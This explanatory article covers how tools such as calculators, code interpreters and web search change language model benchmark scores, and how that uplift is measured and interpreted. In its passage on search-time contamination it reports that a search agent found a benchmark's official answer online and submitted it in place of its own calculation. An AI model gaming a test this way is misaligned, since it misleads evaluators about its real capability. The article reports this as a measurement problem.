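# Tools, code execution and retrieval as amplifiers of language model capability

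## What it means to give a language model tools

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on these models. Since about 2021, developers have been connecting them to other programs, including calculators, search engines, Python interpreters, chemistry databases and the control software of a robotic laboratory. Such a program is a *tool* if the model can call it with text and receive its output as text. With a tool, a model sometimes solves problems that it almost never solved unaided. In other cases its scores barely change, or fall slightly. The phrase "nonlinear amplifier" loosely describes the large improvements, but it combines several claims that need separate evidence.

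### How a language model produces text

A model reads and writes in *tokens*, short chunks of characters such as a word, part of a word or a group of digits. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, which is called its *context*. The surrounding software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. A reply of 300 tokens requires running the model 300 times.

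Generating text one token at a time suits prose better than arithmetic. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 12,345 × 98,765, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could not consistently get right. Part of the difficulty is the order in which a model writes the digits. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) explains that GPT-5's tokenizer splits a string of digits into groups of three from the left, so the answer, 1219253925, becomes 121, 925, 392 and 5. A model that answers at once has to write the leading digits first, although they depend on carries from the columns to their right, whereas long multiplication by hand starts from the right.

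The resulting mistakes tend to look reasonable. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplications, with prompts containing only the problem and an equals sign. One model, Qwen3.5-2B, got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers missed the true product by only 1.1% on average. Much larger models make similar mistakes, but with larger factors. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) told GPT-5.2 to reply with only the integer. It got every product right when both factors were at most 126, but answered 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82.

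Writing out the working helps a language model a great deal with arithmetic. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 14.2% of multiplications right at its minimal reasoning setting and 97.8% at its maximal one, where it generates much more text before it answers. A model can therefore do some of what a calculator does by generating more tokens.

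A model cannot overcome some other limits by writing more text. *An In-depth Survey of Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Zhao, Jin and Cheng, 2023) gives an example in which ChatGPT could not say where the film *Oppenheimer* premiered, because the film was newer than the model's training text. A model can write a program and then write its probable output, but both texts are predictions, and no processor has run the program. It can also write a correct command for a pipetting robot, but no liquid moves until a robot receives the command. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own."

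### One tool call from start to finish

Bran and colleagues built ChemCrow, a chemistry assistant that connects GPT-4 to 18 tools. Their preprint, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023), lists a Python shell among them. Before the user's question arrives, ChemCrow's context already holds the name of each tool, a description of its use and the form of input it takes, along with an instruction to write under fixed keywords. In that format the multiplication would go like this:

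1. Under the keyword "Thought", the model writes that the product needs exact arithmetic and that Python can do it.
2. It writes "Action" with the name of the Python tool, then "Action Input" with a line of code that prints 12345 * 98765.
3. Generation pauses. Software outside the model reads the request and hands the line to a Python interpreter, which computes 1219253925.
4. The software adds the keyword "Observation" and the number to the context.
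5. The model resumes from a context that now contains the correct product. It writes a final answer, or another thought and another call.

With a tool, the model has to recognise the kind of problem, write a short expression and copy the result, rather than predict ten digits correctly. It can still get any of these steps wrong. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code on long additions, it usually wrote a short Python script and did far better than the models without the tool. Its remaining errors came from answering without calling the tool or copying the result incorrectly.

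The cycle of thought, action and observation comes from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, a name that joins "reason" and "act". They treat a thought as a special kind of action. Ordinary actions, such as searches, return observations from the environment, while thoughts only add to the context from which the model writes its next step. With Google's PaLM-540B and three simple Wikipedia commands, prompts with thoughts scored higher than prompts with actions alone. The scores were 27.4% and 25.7% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, and 60.9% and 58.9% on Fever, a set of claims to verify. These margins are small, and a later critique, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), attributes ReAct's success in AlfWorld, a text-based game, to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the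 test problems. The loop remains in general use whatever the thoughts contribute. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide that covers its GPT-6 Astra model, describes the same loop with structured data in place of the keywords.

### Toolset, harness and tool uplift

A model's *toolset* is the set of tools it gets for a task. The *harness* is the software around the model, which passes tool calls on, returns the results, manages the context and limits steps and tokens. In ChemCrow, an existing framework called LangChain connects the model to the tools. Yao and colleagues limited ReAct to seven steps on HotpotQA and five on Fever, after finding that more steps did not help.

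A model's *no-tools score* is its score on a task set when it answers from its own text alone. Its *with-tools score* is the same model's score on the same tasks when it can call a stated toolset. *Tool uplift* is the with-tools score minus the no-tools score, in percentage points:

U = s(with tools) − s(no tools)

If a model solves 20% of a set of tasks on its own and 65% with a Python interpreter, the interpreter's uplift is 45 percentage points. If a tool misleads the model so that it solves fewer tasks, the uplift is negative.

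An experimenter can measure how well a model trained to use tools performs without them by blocking its tool calls. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) set the probability of the token that opens a call to zero, and OpenAI offers developers a setting with a similar purpose. Schick and colleagues also trained a copy of their model on the same text with the tool calls removed, which helps avoid crediting the tools with gains from the extra training. On three sets of incomplete factual statements, Toolformer beat the best version without tools by 11.7, 5.2 and 18.6 points.

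The difference between a model's scores with and without tools is easy to misread, because the no-tools score depends on how much the model is allowed to write. If a calculator made all of GPT-5's multiplication answers correct, the uplift would be 85.8 points over its score at the minimal reasoning setting and 2.2 points over its score at the maximal setting.

### Three claims inside "nonlinear"

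A nonlinear gain can mean that a model goes from almost never solving a task to often solving it, which can happen without any abrupt change in the underlying skill. Bie and colleagues found that many errors in long addition fall on columns whose digits sum to 9 or 10, where a carry is easy to get wrong, and that these errors occur largely independently of one another. With *n* such columns and an error rate *p* on each, the chance of a correct sum is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 20 columns, cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% raises that chance from about 12% to about 82%. A tool that repairs one small operation can therefore greatly raise the score on a task that repeats the operation often.

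The same tools can help some models much more than others. In the ReAct paper, Yao and colleagues prompted the smaller PaLM models, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, to interleave thoughts with Wikipedia commands. This method performed worst of the four they compared on HotpotQA. After they trained those models further on 3,000 successful examples, it performed best of the four, although the Wikipedia commands had not changed.

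The phrase can also mean that two tools together give more than the sum of their separate gains. Suppose a question asks for the product of two figures that a statistics office published this morning. A model with only a search engine can find the figures but may multiply them incorrectly, and a model with only a calculator doesn't have the figures. Each tool alone could add almost nothing, even though the two together solve the problem. ChemCrow chained tools in this way in its work on an insect repellent. A search tool found a suitable compound, another tool converted its name into a text code for the molecular structure, a planner worked out a synthesis, and an execution tool sent the procedure to IBM's robotic platform.

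The chain makes a combined effect plausible, but demonstrating one requires scores for the model with neither tool, with each tool alone, and with both. Bran and colleagues compared GPT-4 without tools to the full ChemCrow system, so the contribution of any pair of tools is unknown. They also concede that a person with access to the same tools could use them one by one with "likely the same result", so the model's contribution in that episode was to choose the tools and decide their order. Extra tools don't always help. OpenAI advises developers to keep the number of initially available functions small for accuracy, and suggests fewer than 20.

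### A short history

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser with commands to search, follow a link, scroll and quote a passage. A model trained only on ordinary text does not know the format of such commands, so the researchers collected about 6,000 demonstrations from people using the same browser. A year later, ReAct needed only three to six worked examples in the prompt for its Wikipedia tasks. Toolformer, in early 2023, avoided most of the human labour in another way. The model proposed tool calls at many points in a large body of text, and the researchers' software ran them and kept only those whose results made the following words easier to predict. The researchers then trained the model on the text with those calls included. Plug-ins for ChatGPT brought tool use to a consumer product in 2023.

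By 2025 and 2026, tool calling had become a standard part of how developers train and sell models. OpenAI inserts the definitions of available functions into the context in a syntax its models were trained on. Its models from GPT-5.4 onward can search a large catalogue of tools and load the ones they need, and its *Programmatic Tool Calling* lets a model write a program that calls tools and condenses their results. Testing a current model without tools therefore leaves out behaviour that its developer deliberately trained.

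### The question of prediction

Tests of a model alone may not show what it will do once it has tools. This matters to a company deciding whether to release a model, a regulator reading the test results and a customer planning to build on it, because the system people eventually use is the model plus a toolset and a harness. Sato's figure of 126 fairly describes GPT-5.2 answering by itself, but Sato notes that a model with a calculator may have no such limit. Treating 126 as a ceiling for the whole system would be badly wrong. A calculator doesn't eliminate arithmetic errors, however, because the model can still make mistakes when calling it or copying numbers.

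Testing a model with every possible set of tools is impractical. ChemCrow's 18 tools alone allow 262,144 different toolsets, and a developer can add another tool, perhaps long after testing ends, by supplying a program and a plain-language description of it.

The three claims have different implications for prediction. A jump from near zero may be entirely foreseeable. For example, people could guess without an experiment that Python would help a model compute 12,345 × 98,765. Uneven uplift across models is harder to predict. If two models have the same no-tools score on a task set but gain very different amounts from the same toolset, no rule that uses only that score can forecast both gains. If tools reinforce one another, a tester who has measured each tool separately will still underestimate the gain from the full set.

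## How tool uplift is measured and when it counts as nonlinear

To measure tool uplift fairly, an experimenter changes only the toolset between runs and keeps the harness, the instructions and the budget of tokens, steps or money the same. In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on GPT-5.2 translate 400 theorem statements from textbooks and lecture notes into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The agent always received the same role description and guidelines, and only the list of available tools changed. If they had rewritten the instructions for each toolset, a better score might have come from better wording.

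The toolset also needs an exact description. *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2025) tested one agent with three commercial search services on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. The agent solved 56.96% with Brave and 64.24% with Tavily. It used the snippets in the search results to decide which pages to open. Brave took its snippets from the raw text of the page, whereas Tavily supplied summaries written by a language model and an answer to each query. A paper that mentions only "web search" therefore omits a choice that changed the score by about seven points here.

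Repeated runs show how much of a difference could be chance. In *AutoformBench*, a benchmark by Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026), a model completes missing proofs in Lean and can spend up to $200 on each problem. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the same 72 problems three times under identical conditions and solved 43, 44 and 43. It solved 45 after the researchers removed one of its tools, but a difference of one or two problems is too small to be evidence that the tool hindered it.

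### One gain on several scales

Suppose a tool takes one model from 10% to 30% on a task set and another from 85% to 95%. Which model gained more depends on the scale used to measure the gain.

| Scale | 10% to 30% | 85% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 10 |
| Score with tools ÷ score without | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Error reduction | 22% | 67% |
| Odds ratio | 3.9 | 3.4 |

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, p/(1 − p). The first model's odds rise from 0.11 to 0.43 and the second's from 5.67 to 19. The odds ratio, which is the new odds divided by the old, is similar for the two models.

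Percentage points suit a customer who wants to know how many more tasks the system will complete, and error reduction suits someone who has to fix the failures by hand. The odds ratio is better suited to comparing models with very different starting scores, because percentage-point gains are limited near the top of the range and often small near the bottom. A tool that multiplied every model's odds of success by 3.9 would raise a score of 1% to 3.8%, 50% to 80%, and 99% to 99.7%. On a chart of percentage-point gains, the tool would seem to start working in the middle of the range and then stop. However, a tool may not multiply odds by a constant factor, and the ratio gives no useful value when a model solves no tasks or all of them.

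As with the invented scores, the choice of scale can change the conclusion drawn from real ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent trained to research questions on the web, with search on and off. Search raised its score from 28.5% to 40.6% on MedXpertQA, a hard medical test, and from 92.0% to 94.9% on the medical parts of MMLU, an easier one. Measured in percentage points, search helped disproportionately on the hard test (12.2 against 2.9). Measured by error reduction, it helped more on the easier one (36% against 17%). The odds ratios are nearly equal, at 1.7 for the hard test and 1.6 for the easier one.

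### All-or-nothing scoring

The scoring rule can also create a jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about "emergent abilities", which seem absent in small language models and appear abruptly in larger ones. The calculation is the same as for the carries in long addition. If an answer is *L* tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

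exact-match accuracy ≈ *p*ᴸ

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ *L*(1 − *p*)

For a ten-token answer, raising the per-token accuracy *p* from 0.6 to 0.9 raises whole-answer accuracy from 0.6% to 35% and cuts the expected number of wrong tokens from four to one. The change looks like a new ability when measured by whole-answer accuracy and like steady improvement when measured by wrong tokens, although both measures describe the same outputs. A small test exaggerates the contrast, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.6% would score zero on 100 problems more often than not.

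Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on arithmetic with GPT-3 models of different sizes. When they scored answers by how many tokens needed changing, the apparent jumps became gradual improvements. When they kept exact-match scoring but generated more test problems, even the smaller models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One was exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the correct multiple-choice option first.

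These experiments varied model size, but the same formula applies if a tool raises *p*. A model that scores zero without tools may still get most of each answer right, and a tool that fixes the rest will then appear to create the ability from nothing. Partial credit and a larger test would reveal whether the model already had part of the ability.

Partial credit is sometimes worthless to the user, however. AutoformBench counts a task as solved only if Lean accepts every required proof, since a proof with one gap doesn't establish the theorem. Across the nine models that Arnal and colleagues tested, mean success was 66.4% on tasks with one missing proof and 32.5% on tasks with several. Someone who needs all the proofs has good reason to care about the stricter score. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and they don't claim that language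 models cannot have emergent abilities. A jump in finished tasks can matter a great deal in practice even if it was predictable from a smoother measure.

Other researchers dispute how many of the jumps the scoring explains. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, rescored two multiple-choice exams by the probability a model gave to the correct option. Performance still began to improve only after the model's error in predicting its training text fell below a threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that models trained on addition still fell into separate groups of good and bad performers under a continuous score. By contrast, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a reanalysis of leaderboard results for two sets of 1,186 and 4,569 models, in which none of twelve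 benchmarks showed the classic sharp transition. Continuous scoring thus doesn't always remove a jump, though it can rule out the scoring method as the cause.

### Whether two tools add up

For two tools A and B, the interaction is the gain from having both minus the sum of the gains from having each alone:

I = s(both) − s(A only) − s(B only) + s(neither)

A positive value means that the tools reinforce each other, and a negative value means that their benefits overlap. If the value is zero, the combined gain equals the sum of the separate gains.

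*MARS* (2025) contains most of the numbers needed for search and code. Its authors trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, to use tools and tested it on 2,154 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions written by experts. It scored 4.64% with Python alone, 6.12% with Google search alone and 6.72% with both. The table of results has no row for the trained model without tools. With the untrained model's 3.52% in its place,

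I = 6.72 − 4.64 − 6.12 + 3.52 = −0.52 percentage points

That is about 11 questions. The substitution matters because the interaction would be positive if the trained model scored above 4.04% without tools. These results do not show whether search and code reinforce each other.

Zhang and colleagues ran all four conditions for a different pair of tools. One looked up definitions in Lean's mathematical library, and the other compiled the agent's draft and returned the error messages. The table gives the share of theorem statements that the agent translated faithfully.

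| | Without compiler | With compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Without search | 19.75% | 61.25% |
| With search | 33.00% | 62.00% |

The interaction is 62.00 − 33.00 − 61.25 + 19.75, or −12.5 points. Search added 13.25 points to the agent without the compiler and 0.75 points to the agent that had it. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the compiler's messages already supply much of what the agent would otherwise look up. The overlap also appears on the odds scale. If the two odds ratios had multiplied, the agent with both tools would have reached about 76% rather than 62%. However, the agent with neither tool had a single attempt, while the others could take up to 24 steps. A multi-step agent without tools might have scored higher, which would make the overlap smaller.

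When two tools do similar jobs, removing only one can hide how much the model depends on what they share. AutoformBench has two tools that run Lean code, one for trying out fragments and one for building the whole project. On the 72-problem panel, Sol solved 43 or 44 problems with both tools, 45 without the fragment tool, 39 without the build tool, and 4 without either. Nearly all of Sol's successes therefore depend on running Lean code, but removing one tool at a time would suggest that it contributes little. *A Hybrid Approach for Automated Security Pattern Recovery* (2026) traced how this happens with two tools for searching program code. When the researchers removed one, the models replaced its calls almost one for one with extra calls to the other, and the two main accuracy measures changed by less than 0.03.

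A positive interaction between two tools can arise just from the scoring. Suppose a question needs one search and one calculation. Without tools, a model gets each step right 20% of the time, and the right tool raises success on its own step to 90%. If the steps are independent, the model answers 4% of such questions correctly with neither tool, 18% with one and 81% with both. The interaction is 81 − 18 − 18 + 4, or 49 percentage points. Yet each tool multiplies the score by 4.5 whether or not the other is present, and a tester who had measured the success rate on each step with and without its tool could have predicted the 81%. A combined score above 81% would be evidence that the tools reinforce each other in a less predictable way.

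### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a trivia test may represent very different improvements. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, as a common unit. Their compute-equivalent gain is the answer to a hypothetical question: how much more compute would a developer have to spend on training to get the same improvement without the tool? If a model trained with compute *C* reaches a score *p** with the tool, and a model without it needs compute *C*′ to reach *p**, then

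compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" estimates a tool's compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute a model would need to improve as much without the tool. The paper reports no new experiments. It usually derives lower bounds from published scores, by finding a small model with a tool that beat a larger model without one. Toolformer, with 6.7 billion parameters, outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. On translation, Toolformer did not improve significantly even though it could call a translation system, so the gain there was about 1. For a method that retrieves similar passages while a model predicts text, the estimates ranged from close to 1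 on two datasets to 43 on another.

Epoch AI's summary of the study gives the range as 5 to 20 times in its introduction and typically 5 to 30 times in its results. Neither range is specific to tools, because the study covers five kinds of improvement, including better prompts and better training data, and only three of the methods in its main table are tool methods.

The tool estimates also don't isolate the effect of the tools. Toolformer and GPT-3 belong to different model families, so differences in design and training data may account for part of the factor of 20. Davidson and colleagues based the estimate of 13 for WebGPT, OpenAI's browsing model, on a comparison of two ways of improving it, not of models with and without a browser. Giving WebGPT eight times as many human demonstrations helped more than making it about 13 times larger, from 13 to 175 billion parameters. A second WebGPT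 estimate, of more than 220 on a test of truthfulness, includes the benefit of generating several answers and keeping the best one.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a high figure may mean only that extra training helps little on a particular test. They also expect the figure to vary with model size, and suspect that the combined gain from several methods is well below the product of the separate gains. They consider the measure meaningless for tasks that no model can do without tools, which now include much of what people use tools for. Both models that Arnal and colleagues tested solved 1 of 72 problems when they could not run Lean code or search the library by name, and nobody knows how much training would make up the difference. Arnal and colleagues instead plot how many problems each model solves as its limit on dollars, tokens or turns rises, which avoids guessing about models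 that nobody has trained.

### Gains that come from something else

A search tool can raise a model's benchmark score by finding the answers online. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) examined three search agents from the company Perplexity. On about 3% of questions across three popular benchmarks, the agents retrieved a copy of the test with its answers from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. In one case, an agent calculated a wrong answer, then found the official one and submitted that instead. To check that these questions weren't just easier, Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. That drop would change the score on a whole benchmark by at most about half a percentage point.

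The leak was therefore small compared with the total effect of search, which roughly tripled one agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam. But answers can also appear on sites other than Hugging Face. Scores also fell when the researchers limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, so later copies or discussions of the questions may have helped too. Such a limit is hard to enforce. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found search engines' date filters inadequate for tests that depend on hiding later information, and recommends stronger safeguards or a frozen copy of the web.

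Wang and colleagues found far more leakage on older medical exams, which circulate widely on revision sites. On one of these, MedMCQA, the agent retrieved a page with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. Search also produced its largest odds ratio there, 2.6, compared with 1.8 or less on the other five tests. Their headline estimate, that leakage inflates scores by up to 4%, is harder to interpret. It comes from 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It matches the difference between the agent's overall score, 24.8%, and its score on questions for which its searches turned up no benchmark-related sites, 20.8%, but those questions may differ in difficulty from the full set. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions and got all three right. Leaving them out lowers its score by about 1.5 points, to 23.3%.

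A high score on a test of web search can also come from what the model already knows. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models without search tools. MiniMax M2.5 still solved 44.5% of BrowseComp, a benchmark meant to require persistent browsing, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*. Search could therefore have raised its score by at most 55.5 percentage points.

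Budgets are another source of false uplift. An agent that calls tools also gets more turns, writes more text and has more chances to correct itself, and extra writing alone can raise a score, as it did for GPT-5 on multiplication. Token use can also differ widely between harnesses. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), GPT-5.5 used about ten times as many tokens in Codex as in Cursor, with pass rates of 24.0% and 20.7% respectively. Arnal and colleagues first compared the full agent with a single request that allowed no tools and no revision. On 230 problems, Sol's success rate was 70.9% as an agent and 2.6% in a single request, but this difference combines the effects of tools and additional attempts. Their 72-problem panel separates these effects by including a model that could only read and edit files, with the same loop and the same $200 limit. It solved one problem, so the additional turns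 achieved almost nothing on this panel without feedback from Lean.

The remaining danger is an artificially low no-tools score. *Chain of Methodologies* (2025) describes a prompting method that let a small model write and run Python while solving problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model solved 25.4% with the interpreter. Without it, the model still wrote programs but had to guess their output, and it solved 14.1%. When the researchers removed the coding step altogether, it solved 23.3%. The interpreter's uplift is therefore 11.3 points over guessing the output and 2.1 points over not writing code at all. The 11.3 points measure the value of running a program the model has already written. The 2.1 points are closer to what a user would lose if the model were told it had no interpreter and worked the problem out in words.

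Training a model to rely on tools could lower its unaided score in a similar way, though Wang and colleagues' results show no sign of it. With search disabled, Tongyi DeepResearch beat Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model it was built from, on all six medical tests, by 2.2 to 6.7 points. Anyone who compared the searching agent only with the original model would have credited search with gains that came from training. On MedQA, one of the six tests, the agent scored 7.7 points higher than the original model with search and 5.4 points higher without it.

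## Calculators and code execution

A calculator evaluates one expression at a time, while a code interpreter runs a whole program, with loops and conditions, and returns whatever the program prints. Both replace calculation in text, where a model has to write out every step as tokens and can get any step wrong.

The saving is largest when a task repeats a small operation many times. Suppose someone asks how many whole numbers from one to a million are divisible by the sum of their own digits. The number 12 counts, because 1 + 2 = 3 and 12 is divisible by 3, but 13 doesn't. A model working in text has to write a short check like this for every number. At 20 tokens per check, a million checks take 20 million tokens. With an interpreter, the model can write a few dozen tokens instead:

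```
count = 0
for n in range(1, 1000001):
    if n % sum(int(d) for d in str(n)) == 0:
        count += 1
print(count)
```

Raising the limit to a billion would make the text version a thousand times longer and add three digits to the program.

A model that does a million checks in text will make ten mistakes on average, even if it gets each check right 99.999% of the time. If it writes a loop to do the checks instead, it has to get only one condition right, but a mistake in that condition may make all million checks wrong.

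### Lin and Xu's theorems

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, proved two theorems about what a tool adds. They call the complete text of one attempt, including any tool calls and results, a *trajectory*. A model's *support* is the set of trajectories that it has any chance of producing for a given question. That set can include text that would never appear in practice, so they also define an *empirical support*, which keeps only trajectories with at least some small probability ε:

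supp_ε(*p*) = { *y* : *p*(*y* | *x*) ≥ ε }

Here *x* is the question, *y* is a trajectory and *p* gives the model's probabilities. The theorem is that, for some problems and some ε, the empirical support of a model with a tool contains all of the same model's empirical support without the tool, and more.

To show that the tool adds something, Lin and Xu imagine a *random oracle*. This is a black box that returns a random string of *m* bits for each new input and repeats the same string whenever it receives that input again. The question asks for the oracle's output on *x*. A model that can call the oracle sends it *x* and copies the result. A model that can't call it has to guess, and guesses correctly with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If the models are otherwise identical, the probabilities of a correct trajectory *y** are related by

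*q*(*y** | *x*) = *p*(*y** | *x*) · 2⁻ᵐ

where *q* belongs to the model without the tool. With 256 bits, the factor is about 10⁻⁷⁷. Any ε between the two probabilities then puts the trajectory inside one model's empirical support and outside the other's.

This proves that such problems exist but not that they are common. The oracle is also not much like a code interpreter, because its outputs follow no rule and so no program could calculate them. It is more like a database of facts that the model has never seen, and Lin and Xu extend the argument informally to search engines. They describe the oracle as an idealised version of functions such as SHA-256, which turns any data into 256 scrambled bits. But SHA-256 is a published procedure that a model could in principle work through in text. The obstacle to doing a real calculation this way is the length of the working.

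In their theorem on token budgets, Lin and Xu treat all trajectories that carry out the same algorithm as one strategy. A strategy is in a model's *feasible support* under a budget of *B* tokens if the model can produce at least one version of it that fits. The budget covers the prompt, the model's own text and everything that passes to and from the tool. For many algorithms, the working in text grows with the size of the problem, while the program stays about the same length. Whatever the budget, a large enough problem will therefore exceed it in text but not as a program. Their experiments limited each response to 16,384 tokens, which at 20 tokens per check is enough to check 819 of the million numbers.

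How much context a program saves depends on where its data are. One of the paper's examples is a system of 1,000 linear equations, which a single line of Python can solve. But the system has a million coefficients, and if the model has to read or write them all, they fill the context before any program runs. The program stays short only if the coefficients are in a file or follow a formula. The theorem also leaves out processor time, which limits very large searches however short the code is.

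When a strategy takes too many steps to carry out in text, a model may still be able to find the answer by a shorter method. Adding the whole numbers from one to a million one at a time takes a million steps, but the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives 500,000,500,000 in one line. An interpreter helps most when no such shortcut exists or when the model doesn't find it.

According to both theorems, the model also loses nothing by having the tool, since it can still produce any text solution without calling it. This assumes that the model can avoid calling the tool whenever that would be better. The proof about empirical support also has a gap, because it shows only that each text solution keeps a probability above zero. A model that calls Python on half its attempts may produce a particular text solution half as often as before, which could bring that solution's probability below ε.

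### Mathematics scores with and without Python

Researchers were measuring gains from code well before this theory. In early "program-aided" methods, a model turned a word problem into a program, and an interpreter ran it to get the answer. To find how many rolls a baker has left after filling 14 trays with 12 rolls each and selling 95, the program would multiply 14 by 12, subtract 95 and print 73. In *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) credit the approach to Chen and colleagues and to Gao and colleagues, whose papers first circulated in late 2022, and put the gains on school mathematics at up to 13.5%.

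Gains can be larger on competition problems. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (Bai, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small model specialised in mathematics, with and without code. The table lists the tests from easiest to hardest for the model without code.

| Test | Text only | With code | Gain in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.0% | 78.8% | 3.8 | 1.2 |
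| AMC 2023 | 45.2% | 59.3% | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 8.1% | 25.8% | 17.7 | 3.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 5.0% | 18.8% | 13.8 | 4.4 |
| OlymMATH | 3.4% | 18.4% | 15.0 | 6.4 |

Code seems to have helped this model disproportionately on hard problems. The gains on the four harder tests are similar in percentage points, but the odds ratio rises steadily with difficulty. In Wang and colleagues' study, by contrast, search multiplied the odds by nearly the same factor on a hard medical test and an easy one.

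As with GPT-5's multiplication, working at greater length in text can make up for the lack of a tool. Bai and colleagues trained a related 7-billion-parameter model to use Python, and it averaged 34.4% on the two AIME tests and OlymMATH with responses of about 1,700 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model of the same size trained to reason at length in text, averaged 44.7% without code but wrote about 13,800 tokens per response, roughly eight times as many. The two models had different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tool.

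AIME is now too easy to reveal much about the strongest models. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI's o3 at 98.7% and o4-mini at 99.5% on AIME 2025, both with tools, and the earlier o1 at 79.2% without tools. The difference of about 20 points can't be attributed to Python alone, because o3 and o4-mini are also newer models.

### What repeated attempts reveal

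An average score can't show whether a tool brings new problems within reach or only makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve. To separate these effects, Lin and Xu used *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem on a fraction *q* of its attempts, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). If Python only improved reliability, its advantage should mostly disappear with that many attempts.

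Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 mathematics problems while it could run Python. They compared it with a text-only model on AIME 2024 and 2025, which have 30 problems each, and on the 512 hardest problems in the Omni-MATH collection whose answers software could grade reliably.

| Test | Text, one attempt | Python, one attempt | Text, 256 attempts | Python, 256 attempts |
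|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

After 256 attempts, Python's advantage shrank to two problems on one AIME test and three on the other. On Omni-MATH it shrank only from 15.4 to 13.7 points. Eight attempts with Python solved 68.7% of the Omni-MATH problems, slightly more than 256 attempts without it. The model with Python solved 79 problems that the text model never solved, and never solved 9 that the text model did.

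Some of this advantage may come from training. Lin and Xu also trained a text-only version of the model, but they label the text model in the pass@k comparison simply as Qwen3-8B, which suggests that it lacked the extra training. This matters most for single attempts, because earlier studies they cite found that such training in text raises the score on one attempt but often lowers it after many. The untrained model may therefore be a fair or even generous baseline at *k* = 256. Bai and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before any tool training, with ordinary prompts and with a prompt that offered Python. On all four tests, pass@k was clearly higher with code. At large *k*, this untrained model with code also beat the version they had trained to use code.

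The token limit also matters. Bai and colleagues measured a score of 44.6% on AIME 2024 for Qwen3-8B working in text with a limit of 10,000 tokens. Lin and Xu's text model scored 63.3% with a limit of 16,384. Other settings may have differed, but responses in the first test averaged almost 9,300 tokens, so many probably reached the limit. A limit above 16,384 tokens might have narrowed the gap that Lin and Xu measured, which would fit their theorem about token budgets.

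A high pass@256 is also a poor measure of what a user would receive, because someone still has to pick out the correct answer from 256 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time.

### Problems that need little computation

A Python interpreter can help a language model even on problems that call for insight more than calculation. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how far standard computation could solve each Omni-MATH problem, from 1 (wholly abstract) to 5 (solvable with a textbook algorithm). Python helped most on problems rated 4 or 5, but on problems rated 2.5 or lower, the model with Python still led the one without it by about 9% after 256 attempts.

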